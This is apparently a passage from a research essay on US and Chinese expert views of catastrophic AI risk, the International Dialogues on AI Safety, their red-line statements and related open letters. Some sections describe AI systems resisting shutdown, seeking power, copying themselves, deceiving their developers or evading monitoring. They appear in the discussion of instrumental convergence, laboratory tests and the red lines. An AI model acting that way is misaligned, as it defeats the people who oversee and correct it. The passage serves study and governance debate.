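Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by experts and officials in both countries. They first searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They drew more search terms from the results, such as the Chinese for "existential risk" and for "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They gave priority to officials, senior professors at top universities, people at leading AI companies and others likely to advise governments. They used a similar method for the United States, concentrating on policymakers and on testimony to government bodies.

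The statements describe loss of control in similar ways. Bengio told a US Senate committee in 2023 that a system whose goal implies keeping itself running has, in effect, a survival objective, and that a mistake in its goals could then have severe consequences. Fang Binxing, a network-security specialist in Guangzhou, warned in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default.

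These quotations show that prominent people in both countries hold the belief, but not how common it is, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. Experts who found the idea silly would also seldom use the pair's search terms, and most researchers never speak publicly on the subject. Wasil and Durgin say that their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive, and they describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an "influential minority". MIRI's collection has the same limitation, and MIRI also has a cause to promote.

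Chinese statements need extra care because experts there generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party, and some repeat messages that officials have given them. But *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that they have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. Most of its sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences, so the warnings are unlikely to be a show for foreigners. Some experts may still be giving warnings mainly to look far-sighted.

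Scientists who use the same words can also hold different beliefs. In 2022 Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, said that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary. He meant unreliable neural networks, and his main examples of present danger were biased algorithms and deepfakes. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons. Huang comes closer to Western thinking. A 2021 paper he wrote with six colleagues divided the dangers of AGI into opaque models, unreliable algorithms and "uncontrollability of consciousness", which roughly matches an earlier Western scheme. But the paper uses "consciousness" sometimes for efficient learning and sometimes for the ability to evade human control.

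### How common the belief is

Surveys are better evidence of how widely researchers share a view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) sent a survey to almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

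Two surveys took place in China. For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) circulated an open questionnaire through the messaging app WeChat. They defined "strong AI" as systems that equal or surpass humans in every respect. For *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) polled students at Peking and Tsinghua universities.

| Survey | Carried out | Respondents | Coverage of China | Result |
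|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun | 2021 | 1,032 people, 29% of them AI scholars or developers | Whole survey | 68% thought strong AI would pose an existential risk; 77% thought people should develop it |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Part of a wider Asian group | 38–51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction |
| Corvino and Li | April 2024 | 1,028 students | Whole survey | 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race; 64% disagreed |
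| O'Donovan and colleagues | Mid-2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | About 8% worked there | 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry; 4.0% named alignment and control |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | 17 experts from all of Asia | Average chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The two large international surveys are compatible, though they appear to conflict, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about fraud or fake news, which are happening now. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 questionnaire for a related reason. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates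 Apocalyptic Risks* that its questions took the existential threat for granted. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they tried three versions of the extinction question and the median was always 5 or 10 percent. This addresses small changes of wording, but Dietterich objected to the subject matter of the questions. Testing different wordings also cannot correct for who chose to reply. About one in seven of those invited took part in the 2023 survey, and 7.6 percent in O'Donovan's.

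Saeri and colleagues report the most alarming numbers, but their definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, far short of extinction. Many of the paper's authors also sat on its expert panel, including Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers. To some extent, then, members of the network were reporting their own opinions.

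None of the five gives a reliable figure for AI researchers in China today. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 10 percent among people who had graduated in Asia and 5 percent among those from Europe or North America. But Asia includes India, and many of these graduates now work in the West. O'Donovan's questionnaire was only in English. The results of the two Chinese surveys differ widely, partly because Zeng and Sun asked about a hypothetical machine superior to humans, while Corvino and Li asked about AI in general. Students also had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, so some may have been careful about what they wrote. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew Chinese research circles said that most people in them doubted an intelligence explosion, and a Chinese professor said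 that companies mainly wanted to make money from applications.

The warnings therefore come from a minority of the profession. Ahmed says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that newcomers may mistake the media prominence of AI safety figures for expert consensus. People in AI safety hold the belief much more strongly than other researchers. At a 2026 summit for the field's leaders, 59 respondents gave a median 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a comment on the results, notes that such a group selects for people who are concerned. That selection would be a flaw in a poll of the profession but not for Haas's test, since only the members need to share the belief.

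*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) helps to explain the division. In its survey of 111 AI experts, some saw AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that people may be unable to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the field's central arguments.

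### What counts as evidence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that a system can pursue almost any goal more effectively if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A sufficiently capable system might therefore resist shutdown or seek power even if nobody designed it to. This is a thought experiment, and how convincing it is depends on whether real systems will plan this way.

Bengio and his colleagues add an argument from severity in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if the harm is great enough, and they think some scenarios of human extinction are hard to dismiss. This reasoning is sensible for insurance, but it makes the warning difficult to disprove, because the argument still holds when the estimated probability is very low. It is hard to say what finding would lead people who hold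 this view to withdraw from the debate, as Haas's theory expects them to.

Forecasts do not settle the question either. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, which means nearly the same thing, the even-odds date was 2116. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, warn that such predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

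The most systematic criticism comes from *AI going rogue?* (2026), a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, two of whom are at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and one at the University of Fribourg. They searched two large academic databases for work on AI and existential risk, found 233 items and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of them read each paper. They looked at how the papers defined AI and estimated probabilities, and what social conditions they assumed.

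Bareis and colleagues conclude that speculative concepts and comparisons with humans dominate this literature. Many papers present AI as humanity's competitor, or make the danger depend on machines becoming conscious. One predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few examine who would own the data centres, or what companies and governments would be doing while humans lost control of AI. Bareis and colleagues think such futures are impossible to prove or disprove and distract regulators from present harms and from the power of large technology companies.

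The criticism is fair to much of the work covered by the review, but the review left out the field's most relevant work. Its search, run in September 2024, used phrases such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which a technical paper on deceptive behaviour in language models need not contain, and it excluded anything without peer review. As Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes, researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual world outside academia. This exposes them to the charge of avoiding scrutiny, but it also means a review of journals will miss many of their best arguments.

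The scientists mainly reply that they no longer depend on scenarios, because they can give a current model a task in a controlled setting and record whether it deceives its users or evades monitoring. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, distinguishes a system's capability to undermine human control from its propensity to do so, meaning how often and why it acts against its developers' wishes. In mid-2025 the agenda reported growing evidence of the relevant capabilities, but judged them still too weak to cause loss of control and found no consensus on how likely that outcome was.

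Laboratory tests answer part of the Karlsruhe criticism. A model that disables its monitoring has done so whether or not it is conscious, and a sceptic with access to the model can repeat the experiment. But the results support only the early steps of the argument, so a sceptic can accept them all and still doubt that catastrophe would follow. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that researchers had described the path from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It gave the example of computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

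Researchers also disagree about which tests matter. *Mind the Gap!* analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that people who study AI safety work largely apart from those who study AI ethics, including present harms such as discrimination. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that AI safety researchers do not yet accept research on human subjects as a necessary part of evaluation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that requires documentation and outside verification, which suggests that the field does not yet have settled standards.

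### One community or two

Researchers accept laboratory tests from other countries more readily than the field's other kinds of evidence. Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and Western researchers can judge that work by familiar standards. Informal arguments are harder to get accepted abroad. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticises some of Huang's and Zhou's ideas as half-formed and suggests that they have not faced the kind of debate common on LessWrong, a web forum popular with Western safety researchers. But a professor in Beijing has no particular reason to accept debate on that forum as the test of an idea.

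People also mean different things by "safety". Wang calls the word a "boundary object", a term that lets groups work together without agreeing on what it means. In Chinese, *anquan* means both safety and security. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese technical standard under which companies should be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. The same standard lists content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main security risks.

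Scientists may agree with one another more than their governments do. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a participant in unofficial talks writes that many Chinese and American experts have similar concerns, and lists loss of control among the subjects they discuss. The participant has a stake in the talks, but the account fits the public statements. Another CISS commentary argues that AI lacks the measurable indicators and firmer scientific consensus that climate change has, and that governments therefore describe AI's risks in ways that suit their own strategies.

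The evidence fits two overlapping communities better than one. The Western AI safety field has shared values, a strong causal belief and a broad policy aim, but its standards of evidence are unsettled. The Chinese scientists who warn about loss of control are a smaller and looser group. They broadly share the causal belief and much of the policy aim, but most did not come from the movement that gave the Western field its values. The overlap consists mainly of senior scientists who sign joint warnings and researchers who run similar tests. This overlapping group comes close to meeting Haas's definition if the policy aim is testing and red lines, but falls short if the aim is to slow AI down.

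Even within the overlap, a signature does not reliably predict what a scientist will do at home. Huang has called for as much investment in managing AI's risks as in developing it, but the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou's laboratory, by contrast, supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China.

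## How the International Dialogues on AI Safety work and what they agreed

The senior scientists who link the Chinese and Western groups work together mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of closed meetings. Four professors started it in October 2023. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other two are Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

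According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an announcement by one of the organisers, the founders wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction. They therefore planned from the start to persuade governments. By April 2026 the group had met five times and issued a joint statement each time. Its warnings have become more urgent and more detailed, but it has dropped some of its boldest demands.

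### How a meeting works

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, ran the first meeting jointly with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts private discussions. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked on that meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum to continue the series. FAR.AI's profiles, *Fynn Heide* and *Conor McGurk*, describe Heide as a specialist in Chinese technology policy and McGurk as a former engineering manager at Meta. The forum began as a project inside FAR.AI, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced its independence in May 2025. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board.

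In October 2023 Heide also co-wrote a guide to holding such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). It advises organisers to invite people who will follow the meeting's rules and look beyond official positions, and who have good connections to the groups the organisers hope to influence. It also suggests adding people from third countries, so that the Americans and Chinese feel less like opponents. Participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. This is sensible advice for reaching agreement, but an agreement reached this way is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, because the organisers have picked people who already want to solve the problem.

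The guide also recommends politically neutral funding. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account of the first four meetings, states that the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The forum has been less strict about ties to governments. Its partner for the second meeting was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Guest and colleagues call a quasi-government organisation. The academy receives national and city government funding and develops advanced AI models itself.

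Participants agree on a statement in a few days. In Beijing and Venice, they spent the first day discussing risks and remedies and drew the statement from those discussions. Some of the text is probably drafted beforehand, since the London statement contains well over a thousand words of detailed policy. Heide also led a delegation to Tsinghua the month before the London meeting to discuss AI safety with Yao and others, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports.

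The scientists then present the text to people with more power. In Beijing and Shanghai they met senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice they met a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The organisers write that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but they do not name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argued that the value of such exchanges would depend on whether their findings reached policymaking. It also warned that politicians can co-opt independent experts or blame them.

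Guest and colleagues expect much of the dialogues' influence to come from participants' private conversations with their own institutions. If they are right, the published statements are an incomplete measure of what the meetings achieve, but private influence is hard for outsiders to confirm.

### From Oxford to Shanghai

The first group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and published its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text. The signatories believed that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades". They discussed misuse first, then loss of control. They considered misuse the nearer danger because users could easily get around developers' safety filters.

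The participants wanted governments to require registration of all models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and make frontier developers submit to independent audits. They also asked for red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should be allowed to have or show. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

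The founders emphasized different points to the press, all compatible with the statement. Russell said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Zhang asked governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, and Yao called for global cooperation.

In March 2024 the Beijing group proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Oxford signatories had not specified any.

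| Red line | What no AI system should do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence unduly |
| Weapons | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
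| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines |

These are much more concrete than the Oxford demand, but "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" leave regulators a lot to decide. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. To put pressure on governments, they proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules. They also repeated the call for a third of research budgets to go to safety.

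The Venice meeting in September 2024 was meant to work out how to enforce the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Participants made three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the first of which was for emergency preparedness. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reporting, warning thresholds and contingency plans.

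Under the second proposal, a developer whose model passed a warning threshold would have to submit a safety case before deploying it. A safety case is a detailed argument that a design is safe, like those engineers make in other dangerous industries. Independent auditors would check the argument, and monitoring would continue after release. The third proposal was for international funds to develop ways for governments to verify what developers, and eventually other governments, claimed about their systems. Possible tools included audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

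The text seems to have changed around the time of publication. In the archived official version, the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. Gardels's article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published soon after the meeting, quotes a version in which the target is still a third. Gardels edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, so he probably got the text from the participants. Futurism, a technology news site, found the statement relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise.

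The Shanghai meeting in July 2025, which was about AI deception, dealt with that question more directly. Its signatories cited a growing number of experiments to support their claim that some existing systems "demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked governments to require safety evaluations before and after release. They also wanted red lines that could be verified worldwide, with an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems designed to be safe from the outset. The statements do not necessarily represent every participant's views. Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the meeting, took part but is not on the published list of signatories, although two of the laboratory's researchers are.

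### London and the turn to misuse

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the dialogue's statement in English and Chinese. The signatories predicted that within a year, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that had belonged to states. They thought some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged.

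The signatories asked governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, and to develop their own capacity to test frontier AI for hacking ability. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds above which a model would need testing before release and might be delayed. The signatories wanted these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Developers would give trusted defenders early access to their most capable models to help them repair vulnerable software, and would check the identity of other users.

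The second concern was biological misuse. The signatories reported that in two years, frontier AI had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting. They proposed mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They also wanted developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data, especially for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them.

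Loss of control appears once, in the final paragraph, among the "broader set of risks ahead". The statement contains no red lines, no target for safety spending and no mention of existential risk. Its timescale is also much shorter than those of the Oxford signatories, who wrote of the coming decades, and the Beijing signatories, who wrote of "our lifetimes". The London forecast can be checked in April 2027, which makes it easier to refute than anything in the Oxford or Beijing texts.

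The English and Chinese versions differ in some details. In English, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, so neither pair of figures is likely to have come from a careful estimate.

The Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements cover both loss of control and misuse, and the Shanghai meeting, only nine months before London, was mainly about loss of control, so the group did not move steadily from the first to the second. The organisers may simply choose a different theme each time, but the contrast between Shanghai and London is sharp enough to need a better explanation, and two are plausible.

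One explanation is new evidence. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that on 7 April the American company Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. The London meeting opened ten days later. The organisers had presumably chosen the theme before then, so the model probably explains why the statement was urgent better than why it covered this subject. Bengio had also given a warning a few months earlier, in an interview that Transformer published as *Yoshua Bengio*. He pointed to cyberattacks in late 2025 in which hackers had used Anthropic's coding tool, and said AI's ability to help hackers had grown much faster than defenders' ability to detect and block them.

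The other explanation is that the scientists were looking for something governments would accept. The Venice statement dropped the word "existential" in 2024, before any of this evidence about hacking. The London group's choice of which attackers to discuss also fits this explanation. Guest and colleagues had advised organisers to spend little time on military uses of AI, including cyberattacks, because countries tend to see national security as a contest only one of them can win. The group avoided this problem by discussing only non-state attackers, whom the US and China can both oppose. But the hackers in Bengio's own example allegedly had Chinese state backing.

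Governments were receptive to this message. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave a similar warning about AI and cyberattacks, saying that the timeline was "not years, it is months", as CARE's *Intelligence agencies warn that AI is months away from causing havoc* (2026) reports. The agencies study hackers themselves and had seen the same new models, so their warning does not show that they were following the scientists. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the text of a statement from a Chinese government conference that July, includes both the threat to critical infrastructure and a call to keep AI under human control, so fear of offending Beijing does not explain why loss of control received so little space.

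New evidence explains well what the London group included, but the group's wish to be heard better explains what it left out, particularly state hackers and red lines. Researchers could test this against earlier drafts or frank interviews with the drafters.

The absence of red lines is striking because the scientists' own evidence suggested that AI had come close to crossing some of them. In Beijing they had wanted to ban systems that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own or give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction. In London they reported that frontier AI could perform offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks, and that it outperformed experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens. They did not say whether any system had crossed a line, and they asked for testing and delay rather than shutdown.

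### Who signs

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. Its Venice list omits Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, but FAR.AI's copy of the site lists both as Venice signatories, and the figures below include them.

| Meeting | Signatories | Based in China | Had signed an earlier statement |
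|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 | – |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Venice, 2024 | 33 | 12 | 18 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 21 |

The lists contain 58 different people. Of these, 28 signed at least twice, and seven signed all four statements: the founders, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the organisers Heide and Gleave. The share of returning signatories rose from just under half in Beijing to about two-thirds in Shanghai. Some increase was likely anyway, because each meeting adds to the pool of people who can return.

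This is a cohesive group by Cross's standard, and repeated meetings probably make agreement easier. They also make each new agreement less informative, since many of the people agreeing had agreed before. The best evidence that the group is expanding comes from China. Nine of the 13 newcomers in Beijing and eight of the 11 in Shanghai were based in China. Local hosts may have found it easier to invite local people, but those people still signed warnings about catastrophe.

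Few signatories work for governments. Going by the posts IDAIS lists, Ong Chen Hui is a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Kwok-Yan Lam directs Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Wei Kai and Hu Naying work at a research academy under China's industry ministry. Karine Perset works for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. Including staff of state-backed laboratories would raise the Chinese total.

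No signatory lists a post in the American or British government. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, reported that British officials had signed the Beijing statement, but none of the 24 people on the statement's published list has such a post. The signatories include former officials, such as the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Sana Khareghani, who ran the British government's Office for AI, and Robinson.

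This is normal for Track Two talks. But in Haas's theory, experts secure lasting influence by taking government posts, and the serving officials on these lists come from Singapore and China. Employees of the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun have signed, but Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only signatory who lists a job at one of the leading American developers.

All four founders also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which lists Russell, Yao and Zhang among its experts. Because of this overlap, an official who finds the same view in the dialogues, the Consensus and the report has not found it in three independent sources.

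### What states have not taken up

No state appears to have adopted the most demanding proposals. None requires a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, or makes access to its market depend on an international audit of another country's AI rules. No government has built the capacity to shut down every copy of a dangerous system, and this may be impossible for open-weight models, whose release the London signatories call irreversible. The Venice group also suggested that AI engineers should have a personal legal or professional duty to protect the public, as doctors do, but this has had no visible result.

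Governments have done more about registration and reporting. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify regulators about them and to report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden issued an order on 30 October 2023 requiring companies to report their largest training runs. The Oxford statement came out a day later, so its published text cannot have prompted the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

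The international body that the Venice group wanted does not exist, although diplomats now have many places to discuss AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which G7 leaders met AI executives, all 193 UN members were invited to a first global dialogue on AI governance, and China prepared its own conference. None of these meetings created an authority that could audit a developer or coordinate accident response. The Safe AI Forum is still working on the details, and MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, an advertisement for a research training programme, invites fellows to draft standards for reporting incidents and procedures for managing a crisis.

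The London proposals are too recent for a fair test. They also require less of governments. Governments can start most of them domestically, with testing, stronger infrastructure and access controls, and several extend work that governments or companies had already started. If states carry them out, it will be harder to credit the scientists than if a state adopted the market-access rule, which few others were proposing.

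### The Pugwash comparison

The organisers took Pugwash, the Cold War meetings of Soviet and Western scientists, as their main model. Guest and colleagues also cite research on "epistemic communities" in nuclear arms control as a reason to expect such dialogues to work. The Beijing signatories wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had helped avert "thermonuclear catastrophe" and that humanity needed to coordinate again.

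Guest and colleagues warn that lessons from decades ago may no longer apply and that Chinese scientists had relatively little involvement in Pugwash, though they think the Soviet Union is a reasonable stand-in for China today. They also write that Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans considered sympathetic to communism. The Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks.

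IDAIS members face similar suspicion. The American senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who have both signed IDAIS statements, to discuss AI safety. Parts of the American media and political establishment criticised their inclusion, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on China.

Gardels goes further, crediting Pugwash with influencing several arms treaties and presenting IDAIS as a similar effort by "disinterested scientists" against companies and national rivalry. But the test-ban talks support a more modest view of Pugwash, because the scientists' "black boxes" did not settle the dispute over inspections. Some IDAIS signatories, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI, also founded or work for AI companies.

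The comparison with Pugwash is weakest on who controls the technology. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so a scientist who persuaded a leader had persuaded the person in charge of them. Private companies build most frontier AI, so IDAIS has to influence them too, directly or through regulation. The Pugwash scientists could also offer negotiators a working instrument, the seismometer, whereas the Venice group had to ask governments to pay for research into verification.

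## Open letters, joint papers and shared research agendas

Only a few dozen people attend an IDAIS meeting, but many of them also sign texts meant for a wider public. Signing an open letter only involves adding a name, while co-writing a paper commits people to an argument. Contributors to a research agenda have to agree on which technical problems matter.

People can learn more from a signature when the signer gave up or risked more by signing. Economists call an action a costly signal if someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by taking it. A company that makes unreliable refrigerators would lose money on a ten-year guarantee, so customers can learn more from a guarantee than from an advertisement.

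A signature on an open letter is stronger evidence of what the signer believes when signing has drawbacks. Suppose half the scientists in a field believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and 90 percent of them would sign a letter about it. If signing has no drawbacks and 80 percent of the non-believers would sign too, the chance that a signer is a believer is 53 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent for the whole field. If the drawbacks are enough to reduce the share of non-believers who would sign to 10 percent, but don't deter the believers, the chance rises to 90 percent.

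### Three open letters

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's staff confirmed the names by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

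The organisers won over the chief executives partly by asking for less. Two months earlier, the open letter that Zeng and Huang signed had called for a six-month pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI had criticised that letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was necessary. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) notes that the new sentence did not mention a pause. The earlier letter drew more than 33,000 signatures, but companies ignored it, according to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*.

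The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on international red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. About 200 people had signed it at the launch, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, and the campaign now lists more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations. One signatory is Emanuel Adler, whose study of the Cold War arms controllers helped establish the theory of epistemic communities.

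The campaign does not endorse any specific red line, so someone who mainly wants to ban autonomous weapons can sign the same text as someone who mainly fears AI systems that copy themselves. The IDAIS scientists, by contrast, had endorsed five specific red lines in Beijing in 2024.

The campaign's own account of its progress lists contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops, but no agreement and no government that has promised to negotiate one. It also reports that the same six kinds of risk came up independently at every workshop. The campaign convened all six workshops, which weakens this as evidence of convergence.

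The third letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which the leading companies are trying to build. It defined superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support. The wording left signatories some room to interpret what they were asking for. Russell, who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

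| Letter | Signatories | Chinese signatories include | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, May 2023 | Hundreds | Zhang Ya-Qin, dean of Tsinghua's AIR; Zeng Yi, professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Zhan Xianyuan, assistant professor at Tsinghua; Zhang Jianyi, professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | Meta's leaders |
| Red lines, September 2025 | More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations | Andrew Yao, professor at Tsinghua; Zhang Ya-Qin; Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College; Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Tang Jie, founder of Z.ai | Chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
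| Superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 800 at launch, later more than 71,000 | Andrew Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin | Sam Altman; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI; Elon Musk |

Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* highlighted Yao and Zhang among the signatories of the superintelligence statement. Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed people who had not signed, including Altman, Amodei and Suleyman, who had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, and Musk, who had signed the pause letter.

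Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, and the Beijing Academy signed the red-lines call as organizations. None of the leading American developers signed, but some of their senior staff did as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists many of these companies' researchers and engineers.

### What signing costs a dean, a laboratory head and a professor

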